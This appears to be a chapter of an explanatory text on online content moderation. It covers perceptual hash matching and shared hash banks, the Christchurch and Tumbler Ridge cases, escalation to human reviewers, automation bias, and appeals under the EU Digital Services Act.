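An exact hash is a fingerprint that changes completely if a single pixel changes. If two files have the same exact hash, they are almost certainly identical. However, when a messaging app compresses a photograph, it alters many pixels, so the copy's hash no longer matches the original's.

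A perceptual hash stays similar when a file still looks or sounds similar. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple version. Software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it to 8 rows of 8 squares and calculates their average brightness. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for every other square, which makes a 64-bit fingerprint. To compare two photographs, it counts the positions where their fingerprints differ.

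Suppose a platform has stored the fingerprint of a forbidden photograph and counts an upload as a match if its fingerprint differs by at most 10 bits. Someone uploads a copy saved at lower quality. One row of the fingerprint's grid changes from 10110010 to 10110110, and one bit flips in another row. The fingerprints differ by only 2 bits, so the platform blocks the copy. Someone else edits the photograph heavily enough to change 14 bits, and the platform lets it through even though a person would recognise it at a glance.

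In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) tested pHash, a common 64-bit perceptual hash, on edited copies of 250,000 photographs. Recompressing a photograph changed its hash by less than 1 bit on average, while some heavier edits changed more than 10. The hashes of unrelated photographs differed by about 31 bits, close to the 32 expected by chance.

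The platform could catch the heavily edited copy by allowing 15 differing bits. To see what that would cost, assume that the fingerprints of innocent files are random. The chance that one of them falls within *t* bits of one stored fingerprint is

P(*t*) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. With *t* at 10, the chance is about one in 100 million. But the platform compares every upload with every stored fingerprint, so if it has stored a million of them, about 1% of innocent uploads will match something.

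| Differing bits allowed | Light edit (2 bits) | Heavy edit (14 bits) | Innocent uploads flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Caught | Missed | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | Caught | Missed | About 9,900 |
| 12 | Caught | Missed | About 204,000 |
| 15 | Caught | Caught | Nearly all |

The fingerprints of unrelated real pictures can be more alike than random strings of bits. *MONET* (2026) describes using pHash to remove more than 21 million apparent duplicates from a large image dataset. Some groups of unrelated pictures had fingerprints only 1 bit apart. One group included a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background.

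Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer. Meta's PDQ method uses 256 bits, and its developers consider two fingerprints a confident match if they differ by 30 bits or fewer (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019). Two random fingerprints would practically never be that close. Even so, McKeown and Buchanan found two supposedly unrelated photographs whose PDQ fingerprints differed by only 10 bits. Extra length does not prevent false matches between pictures that the method treats as similar. They also found that some ordinary edits changed far more than 30 bits.

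A platform can also reverse a common edit before it compares files. To catch a football clip that a fan has flipped left to right, it can fingerprint both the upload and its mirror image. This doubles the number of comparisons, so an innocent file has twice as many chances to match by mistake.

AI models can produce fingerprints too. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compared 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video. With image thresholds set to allow one false match in 10 million comparisons, the best AI-based method recognised 75.5% of the altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%. Even this false-match rate would be too high for a very large collection, because an innocent upload compared with 12 million stored fingerprints would produce more than one false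 match on average. Most of the errors came from nearly identical photographs in a product catalogue, so an online shop would have far more trouble than someone posting holiday pictures.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gave the company's account a few days later. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site.

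In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload and took down the other 300,000 after they had appeared. Matching therefore kept anyone from seeing about 80% of the copies that Facebook found.

Facebook had fingerprinted the original, which let it catch copies that looked similar but not many of the others. Some people kept re-editing the video to defeat detection. Many more altered it unintentionally by filming a television broadcast or recording their own screens. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct variants. Rosen contrasts this with official Islamic State propaganda, which circulates in fewer versions because news organisations don't rebroadcast it and ordinary users seldom share it.

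To find more copies, Facebook used an experimental system that matched audio. A recording of a screen may look quite different from the original but have the same soundtrack. Rosen doesn't say how many copies this caught.

Facebook's classifiers had missed the original broadcast, which the company removed in response to a warning from the police. Rosen explains that the classifiers needed thousands of examples to learn from, and that such attacks are rare. The company also had to avoid flagging thousands of streamed video games, since reviewers might then overlook a real attack among them.

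Once Facebook had identified a variant, it could fingerprint that version and block further copies. This adds far fewer chance matches than loosening the threshold. In the invented example, adding 800 variants to a million stored fingerprints would raise the number of chance matches by less than 0.1%, while allowing 15 differing bits instead of 10 would multiply the number by about 1,200. However, a person or another system has to find each variant first.

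Facebook's rule also made matching easier. It banned the footage even in news reports and posts condemning the attack, so software did not have to work out why somebody had shared it. Fingerprints would have been a poor way to enforce a rule with an exception for journalism, because a news report and a tribute to the killer can contain the same images.

Matching did not remove the video permanently. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that copies were still on Facebook a year later, although the company had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack by then.

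### Sharing fingerprints between companies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body that runs a shared hash bank, a collection of fingerprints that its members can search and add to. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook contributed more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video. Other companies could then block those versions without finding them again.

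This cooperation became the model for the Content Incident Protocol, a formal procedure that helps companies exchange information when an attacker's video is spreading. GIFCT first activated it on 9 October 2019, after a shooting in Halle, Germany. According to GIFCT (2019), its founding members were in touch by about 5 a.m. Pacific time. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists the activation at 1:09 p.m. Eastern time, about five hours later. Individual companies were already searching for the video, but the delay was long enough that Facebook, at its average rate for the first day after Christchurch, would have removed more than 300,000 copies.

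GIFCT has since broadened the procedure. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes an option for events where the facts are still very unclear. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) counts 14 activations in 2025. There were seven in 2024, but the criteria changed in between, so the increase doesn't mean attacks doubled.

Kelley and colleagues report that in 2024 the GIFCT bank held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. That is an average of between five and six hashes per item, probably because the bank accepts several kinds of hash for the same file. Members also attach labels that describe the content and any terrorist group behind it. GIFCT doesn't tell members how to act on a match, so one company can remove a file automatically while another sends it to a reviewer.

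The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, runs a larger bank. By the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 300 companies sent it reports that year, which means many of them either used another bank or did no matching.

Matching also saves reviewers a lot of work. Companies sent NCMEC 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 7.3 million were unique. Once staff have labelled a video, software recognises it in later reports, so they don't need to watch it again. In 2023, NCMEC received more than a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme. Kelley and colleagues write that the centre could manage only because software grouped reports about the same or similar material.

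Companies use different fingerprinting methods, and fingerprints made with different methods can't be compared. To switch methods, a fingerprint bank must compute new fingerprints from the original files, which may be illegal to possess. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to reduce this problem for video. The project has helped hash and detect more than 750,000 abuse videos.

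### New material has no original

Fingerprint matching can identify only files that resemble one already in the bank. A new AI-generated image has no entry there, so matching always misses the first copy. Loosening the threshold would only flag more innocent files.

Matching saves more review work when people share the same file more often. If one forbidden image has 1,000 copies, a reviewer can identify the first and software can block the other 999. If somebody generates 1,000 different images and posts each of them once, fingerprints block none of them. Clustering also helps less in that case, because it can combine a million reports about one meme into one group but may leave a million reports about different images as separate cases.

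The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. These videos were still a small part of the charity's work, which included 312,030 confirmed reports that year.

Companies also seem to miss much AI-generated material, or at least fail to label it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified over 158,000 AI-generated images and videos among the files it received. The reporting companies had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated. *Generative AI (GAI)*, published by NCMEC, concludes that NCMEC's staff recognise such files at a far higher rate. Part of the gap arises because the reporting form had no box for AI-generated files until October 2023, and a company may recognise such a file without ticking the box.

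One partial remedy is a watermark, an invisible signal that an AI developer adds to a file when its model generates the file. European Union law requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, and since 2 December 2026 this requirement has applied to systems already on the market in early August. A watermark can show where an image came from, but not whether it breaks a rule. Watermarks also don't help with files from models whose developers don't add them.

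Kazempourradi and colleagues found that one family of watermark detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They recommend checking for the specific code the developer would have used instead of accepting any signal. Watermarks and fingerprints failed on different files, so the two together identified 69% of the altered image copies in a joint test.

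### Reading picture, sound and caption together

If nothing in the bank matches, a platform has to judge the content itself. A multimodal AI model can process several kinds of material, such as pictures, speech and text. It can describe a picture that nobody has fingerprinted, read the words in it and relate both to the caption.

Separate image and text classifiers might each have found nothing wrong with the Polish post about curtains, because the attack depended on connecting the picture with the text.

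Analyzing all parts of a post together could also protect innocent posts. If a reporter narrates violent footage, a model could use the narration to apply YouTube's test for context, which it could not do from the images alone.

It is not yet clear how well such models do this on a real platform. In October 2026 the Oversight Board was still asking the public for research on how LLMs moderate images, video and audio. Meta's figure for average improvement over human reviewers doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't separate video from text.

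A high score on a collection of memes can also mislead. If most of the harmful memes contain an obvious insult, a model can score well by reading only the words. A better test would pair each picture with two captions and each caption with two pictures, with one harmful and one harmless pairing in each case. A model that used only the pictures or only the captions would get exactly half the answers right, so a higher score would have to come from combining them. Researchers could test short videos the same way by swapping their soundtracks.

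People still recognise some altered images and recordings that software misses, because software relies on different features from the ones people notice.

Multimodal models are also expensive. For a one-minute video sampled once a second, the model must examine 60 images as well as the speech. A layered system would therefore check fingerprints first and send the model only files that have no match or might qualify for an exception.

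### Using hash banks with AI

AI developers can run the same fingerprint checks on files that people upload to their systems. This would probably catch a lot, judging by NCMEC's figures. In 2025 it received over 145,000 reports of people using AI on an existing abuse file without a written request, and over 30,000 of people uploading a file with written instructions to generate abuse material. Another 7,000 or so concerned people who had generated or possessed such material. Existing files played a part in about 96% of these reports. The true share is probably lower, because uploads of known files are the easiest cases for a company to detect. Even so, a developer that didn't check uploads would ignore a defence that platforms have used for more than a decade. Some developers have begun to join the shared arrangements, including Anthropic, which joined GIFCT in 2025.

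With clustering, an AI model could also examine one version of a video carefully and apply the decision to hundreds of near-copies, which would cost less and avoid contradictory decisions. But software that adds a file whenever it resembles any member of the group can end up applying one decision to unrelated files. If video A differs from B by 8 bits, and B differs from C by another 8, A and C may differ by as many as 16. Comparing each new file with a version that a person has reviewed prevents this, though it will leave some real variants outside the group.

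A platform that stores one wrong fingerprint in its bank can remove the same innocent picture repeatedly, as Meta did with a Colombian political cartoon. If the bank is shared, the mistake can reach dozens of companies. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that an attacker could also add innocent material to a bank or delete entries from it. Ofcom describes a common precaution of letting many companies search a bank but only a few trusted organisations change it.

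NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add it to the centre's bank. In 2023 the centre hired an outside company, Concentrix, to check all 538,922 unique images and videos then in the bank. NCMEC's *helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* reports that the auditors confirmed 99.99% of them, or all but about 50. The audit measured whether the entries belong in the bank, but not how often an innocent file matches a correct entry by accident.

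Terrorist material is harder to define, and GIFCT's members follow different rules. GIFCT lets them record whether they agree with a label and whether an item belongs in the bank. A disputed entry can prompt a review before an affected user has to complain.

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), which covers intimate images shared without consent, says that a service should have people review more matches when the risk of error is higher, such as when it has set a loose threshold or uses fingerprints that nobody has verified. It also says that services are likely to need to examine some content that the software did not flag, including posts that users reported.

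Deleting a wrong entry from the bank stops new matches but doesn't undo old ones. Every company that copied the fingerprint also has to delete it and restore the posts removed because of it. If a company has trained a classifier on files that matched the bank, the classifier may keep flagging similar pictures after the entry is deleted, so the company also needs to correct the training data and test the model again.

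## Which cases should reach a person?

Hash matching can handle files that somebody has already identified, and models can handle most ordinary posts. The remaining cases need a person, but the first person to see one often lacks the time, knowledge or authority to settle it. Large services therefore arrange reviewers in tiers, which at Meta run from frontline contractors to the staff who write the rules.

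AI developers have similar tiers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation serious enough for a ban, or escalate. A small share of cases go to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

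Each tier spends more time per case than the one below it, so it can take far fewer cases. Five triggers can help choose which cases to escalate.

| Trigger | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Somebody appears to threaten a particular person's life | A specialist in violent threats, at any hour |
| Novelty | No rule fits a post, or a reviewer can't see why people keep reporting it | A regional or language specialist, then the policy team |
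| Reach | A post that reviewers have cleared keeps spreading and keeps drawing reports | A senior reviewer who hasn't seen it before |
| Legal risk | A government asks for a user's data | A lawyer |
| Outside warning | A monitoring group reports a new code word | An investigator who can search for related posts and accounts |

Legal cases alone can keep several people busy. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests.

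One person should have more freedom to decide alone when the company can reverse the decision. A specialist can safely hide a threatening post for an hour, because the company can restore it. Nobody can take back a report to the police, so a second person should approve it first unless someone is in immediate danger.

### Forty reviews of one cartoon

In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted a two-minute video based on Disney's *The Pied Piper*. In this version the rats overran the Croatian city of Knin, and a piper from the village of Čavoglave led them into a tractor, after which they "disappeared forever from these lands". The video never named Serbs. But in 1995 the Croatian army had retaken Knin in an operation that drove out ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. Čavoglave also appears in the title of an anti-Serb song from the war.

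According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, the video had more than 380,000 views. Users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Human reviewers decided about 40 times that it broke no rule, and none of them escalated it. Once enough reviewers had cleared it, software closed further reports automatically.

All the reviewers spoke Croatian, and comments under the video showed that ordinary viewers understood it, so a lack of local knowledge probably doesn't explain the reviewers' decisions. Meta had told frontline reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to judge intent. They seem to have looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats and not found one. Specialists at the next tier were allowed to consider intent, but only the frontline reviewers, who had been told to ignore intent, could send them the video.

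The 40 reviewers more likely shared a mistake than missed the problem independently. If each had had even a 10% chance of seeing it, independently of the others, the chance of all 40 missing it would have been 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A forty-first reviewer with the same instructions would probably have made the shared mistake too. Running an LLM moderator 40 times on the same post with the same policy has the same weakness.

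As with the Polish post about curtains, automatically closing repeated reports discarded a sign that the reviewers had missed something. Meta told the Oversight Board that it encouraged reviewers to escalate when in doubt or when content was "trending", but it had given them no clear threshold for trending. The automatic closures may also have hidden the trend from reviewers.

A fixed rule would be easier to follow. For example, a post that receives 50 more reports after its tenth clearance could go to a specialist who is allowed to consider intent. Organised groups sometimes report their opponents' posts in bulk, so the reports should lead to a review rather than automatic removal. After the specialist decides, the case could stay closed unless someone supplies new information.

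Escalation would not have guaranteed the right answer. When Meta's policy team examined the video in January 2022, it concluded that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech rule but not the letter. Meta later decided, while drafting an explanation for the Board, that the video broke the letter too. The Board also found that the video broke the rule against violent threats, which Meta disputed. Still, the policy team removed the video the first time it studied the case closely, after about 40 frontline reviews had left it up.

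### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

AI moderation systems usually decide the posts they are confident about and send the uncertain ones to human reviewers. This is a good use of reviewers' time for ordinary borderline posts, because a person can improve most on the model's decision when that decision is close to a guess.

Sending only uncertain cases to people works badly against evasion, because when evasion succeeds, the model scores a violation as safe with high confidence. Suppose a model scores 100,000 posts in a day. It removes 1,000, sends 4,000 uncertain ones to people and leaves up 95,000 that score as safe, 200 of which are disguised violations. However skilled the reviewers are, they will find none of the 200, because none of them is in the uncertain group.

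The company could also check a random 1% of the safe group, or 950 posts. On average, the check would include about two of the 200, with a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none. A random check can reveal a problem, but this one would miss about 198 of the 200 posts.

Lowering the threshold so that people see more posts doesn't help much either. If the disguise works well enough, the violations score just like innocent posts, so an extra 10,000 posts from the safe group would contain only about 21 of them. A simple formula explains why. Let *b* be the share of disguised violations in the safe group, *h* the chance that a trigger selects a disguised violation, and *f* the chance that it selects an innocent post. Then the share of violations among the selected posts is

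*bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If the trigger is the model's score and the disguise has fooled the model, *h* and *f* are equal and the formula gives *b* again, so reviewers would do as well by picking posts at random. The company needs a trigger based on something the disguise hasn't changed, such as persistent reports, a link to a banned account or a warning from an outside group. If such triggers select 20% of the disguised violations and 0.5% of the innocent posts, people will review 514 posts, of which 40 will be violations.

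| What people review | Posts reviewed | Disguised violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the model is unsure about | 4,000 | 0 |
| A random 1% of the safe group | 950 | About 2 |
| Extra posts from the safe group, chosen by score | 10,000 | About 21 |
| Posts from the safe group that outside triggers select | 514 | 40 |

The 20% and 0.5% are invented, and a real trigger could do much worse. User reports, for instance, are rare in a closed group whose members all like the post. A platform therefore needs several triggers that fail in different circumstances. In this example, 160 of the 200 violations stay up, at least until reviewers learn from the 40 they found and search for similar posts.

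dig.watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) summarizes a June 2025 panel at which David Sullivan, who leads an industry partnership on trust and safety, said models struggle with new kinds of problem that their training data didn't cover well, and can give wrong answers confidently. Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now said Meta had lowered its confidence threshold for Arabic content from 85% to 25% during crises. At 25%, software acts on posts that it rates as more likely to be innocent than not. If a company lowers its threshold this way without adding reviewers, uncertain cases lose human review during a crisis, when mistakes can do the most damage.

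AI safeguards have fewer outside triggers for review because almost nobody reports a chatbot conversation. The main substitute is the account's behaviour over time. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. That pause would be a natural point for a person to read the conversations together, since a novelist and someone planning an attack could both trigger it.

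### The account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The B.C. government (2026) reports eight people killed and 27 wounded. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's fullest account of its decision is a 26 February letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not report it, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching returning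 banned users had missed.

The routing to human reviewers therefore worked, unlike in the Knin case, but the decision went wrong at the last step. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police and that management decided against it.

Who made that decision, and why, is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by 30 people who were at the school, who allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team took part or that publicity played any role, and says the investigators and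 the legal department both report to him. The public has not seen the full conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold was wrong or staff applied it badly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the failure to alert the police.

Under the changes described in O'Leary's letter, mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI may refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if there is still a potential risk of imminent violence. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary states that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

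Some of these changes seem to have come before the attack. Sixteen days after it, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". If so, staff could have applied the looser criteria to accounts they had already banned, but O'Leary doesn't mention anyone doing this. A company that changes its threshold for reporting threats should recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one. There are probably few of them, and investigators have already done much of the work of reviewing them.

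The second account also shows the limits of a ban. A ban stops somebody from using one account, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and it can leave the company knowing less about what they do next.

### Silence and flooding

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that one call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). No court has tested that claim yet, but if a company doesn't tell the police what it knows, they have no chance to act on it.

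OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In the third quarter of 2026 it made over 200 referrals, which is a rate of at least 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the old one.

Referring more cases to the police can lead them to investigate fewer real plots. For example, if a police unit can properly investigate 20 referrals a week and a company sends 20, two of them about real plots, the unit will investigate both. If the company loosens its criteria and sends 200, four of them about real plots, and the unit picks 20 at random, it will investigate an average of 0.4 real plots a week, down from two. Ranking the referrals would avoid much of this loss, because the police could start with the 20 that the company's investigators consider most serious.

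Child abuse reports can go out in much larger numbers. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. NCMEC can group reports about the same file. A violent conversation usually has no known file to match, and a person has to judge whether the user is serious.

A mistaken or incomplete report can also do serious harm. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after a tip from OpenAI reached them through the FBI. They accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need both sides of such a conversation to tell whether the police prevented a murder or detained an innocent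 man. They also need the messages in their original language. At the 2025 panel, Fatafta recalled a Palestinian construction worker whom the authorities wrongly detained because Facebook had mistranslated his Arabic post.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company supports this with two news stories and hasn't published how many referrals led to arrests or which countries received them. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. To show whether OpenAI's threshold for referrals is right, these reports would need to include how many referrals the police found groundless and how many of the people OpenAI decided not to report later committed violence. The second figure will always be incomplete, because OpenAI may never learn that an attacker had used ChatGPT.

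Governments could set the threshold instead. The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada-wide standards for when AI companies must report a risk. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also wants a legal duty to report violent threats, according to Bond. A clear legal threshold would make it harder for a company to put its reputation first, and a court could check whether it had obeyed. But staff might apply the threshold as literally as the reviewers in the Knin case applied the hate speech rule, and clear any user who never mentions a date or target. A law could avoid this by listing cases that a company must report and leaving its investigators free to report others.

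### Loss of skill and deference to the model

Even if the right cases reach human reviewers, they may not judge them well. Reviewers may lose practice once software handles the easy posts, and they may come to trust the model too much. Most of the good evidence on these problems comes from outside moderation.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 20% correctly and even the most experienced only 46%.

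The same habit would be a problem for the 200 disguised posts, because the model has marked them all as safe. A reviewer who sees that verdict first may simply agree with it. The review software should hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It should then show the answer, since the model may have detected something the reviewer missed.

People also overlook things they rarely find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes a simplified baggage-screening task in which volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the random check of the safe group, only about one post in 475 is a disguised violation, so reviewers might miss many of them. A supervisor can mix known violations into the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch.

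Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could also explain part of the drop.

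In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This is a reason to send reviewers the cases where they have knowledge the model lacks, such as what a tractor means in Knin, instead of having them approve thousands of the model's decisions.

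Moderators may lose their skill faster than doctors do because they get less feedback. A biopsy eventually shows whether a radiologist was right, but a frontline reviewer may never hear what happened to an escalated post. Sending the reviewer the specialist's decision and reasons would take little effort. Reviewers could also spend a day a week on a random mix of ordinary posts to see how people normally talk and notice when a familiar word starts appearing in unusual contexts.

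### The staff it would take

The example of 100,000 posts a day gives a rough idea of the staff required. If a frontline reviewer handles 400 posts a day, the 4,000 uncertain posts need ten people. If each post in the random check takes two minutes and reviewers work on cases for six hours a day, the 950 posts need about five more. The 514 posts from outside triggers take longer because somebody has to look up references, read the comments and examine the account. At ten minutes each, they need 14 people, more than the uncertain posts do, although they make up only about half a percent of the day's total.

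Emergencies also need somebody on duty at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people. Keeping one specialist on duty at all times in each of 50 languages would take about 250 people. That is a small number for a company of Meta's size but far more than most smaller services could employ, so they would have to share specialists or pay them to be on call.

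The specialists also need spare time. If cases arrive at random and one specialist handles them in turn, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the specialist starts on a case:

average wait = average time per case × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of working time the specialist spends on cases. With ten-minute cases, the average wait is 40 minutes when the specialist is busy 80% of the time and over three hours at 95%. Urgent cases can jump the queue only if somebody has recognised them as urgent.

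Frontline reviewers also have to be willing to use the system. A reviewer with hundreds of posts to clear has little reason to spend five minutes explaining why one cartoon seems wrong, especially if a manager counts only speed and agreement with the guidelines. Managers could give reviewers credit for useful escalations and accept that many others will be unnecessary. Escalations also need a team to handle them, which Meta did not always have after its staff cuts.

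Specialists need enough authority to act on what they find. If a manager overrules investigators who want to call the police, the manager should have to record the reason, and someone outside the public relations and legal teams should review it the same day. A written record would have made it much easier to establish who decided what about the Tumbler Ridge account. The legal team can still argue for the user's privacy, which is a serious concern.

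## Do appeals correct errors or give attackers a way in?

An appeal can catch mistakes that both reviewers and software made. It can also return a banned account to its owner, or to someone who only claims to own it, so scammers and hackers have reasons to appeal too.

### From notice to outside review

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs appeals on platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that names the rule or law involved, describes the facts behind the decision and discloses any use of automation. The statement must also list the user's options for appeal, which are the platform itself, an out-of-court body and the courts, as Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

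The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. The law is somewhat unclear about how much those staff have to do. A company could argue that a reviewer who approves hundreds of automated answers an hour is supervising them.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, provisionally found in October 2025 that the complaint form on Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to change this legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according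 to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

The Oversight Board gives Meta more credit in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, which describes a feature from 2023 that lets users add context to an appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals over hateful conduct removals, and 80% of the people appealing added context. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless users could only pick from a list of reasons.

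A user who loses the complaint can go to one of nine certified out-of-court bodies. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these bodies must be independent and charge users little or nothing. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six social platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed post and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. The platform pays for the procedure and must take part in good faith, but doesn't have to follow the result.

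A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though they had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute, which is tolerable for a photograph but slow for a shop that sells through its account.

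### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Users win a lot of appeals. Platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Some services published newer reports in August 2026.

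Maynard calls the share of appeals that succeed the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, but it can differ greatly from the true rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 10,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the people who did break a rule, the platform receives 2,000 justified appeals and 4,500 unjustified ones. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly will overturn 2,000 of the 6,500 removals, or 31%, about three times the error rate. The other 8,000 mistakes aren't counted because nobody appealed them.

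In general,

overturn rate = *ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*]

where *e* is the error rate, *a* is the share of wrongful removals that people appeal, and *b* is the share of correct removals that people appeal. A platform that publishes only its overturn rate leaves all three unknown. Small changes to the example show how misleading the rate can be:

| What changes | Wrong removals | Overturn rate | Wrong removals nobody appeals |
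|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 31% | 8,000 |
| The platform makes half as many mistakes | 5,000 | 17% | 4,000 |
| Twice as many rule-breakers appeal | 10,000 | 18% | 8,000 |
| A tedious form puts off half of all appellants | 10,000 | 31% | 9,000 |

If a company's overturn rate drops from 31% to about 18%, it may have halved its mistakes or just attracted more unjustified appeals. The rate also falls when reviewers wrongly reject justified appeals. If they reject half of them, the rate drops from 31% to about 15%, and the company looks more accurate. To measure its error rate, the company would have to recheck a random sample of all its removals.

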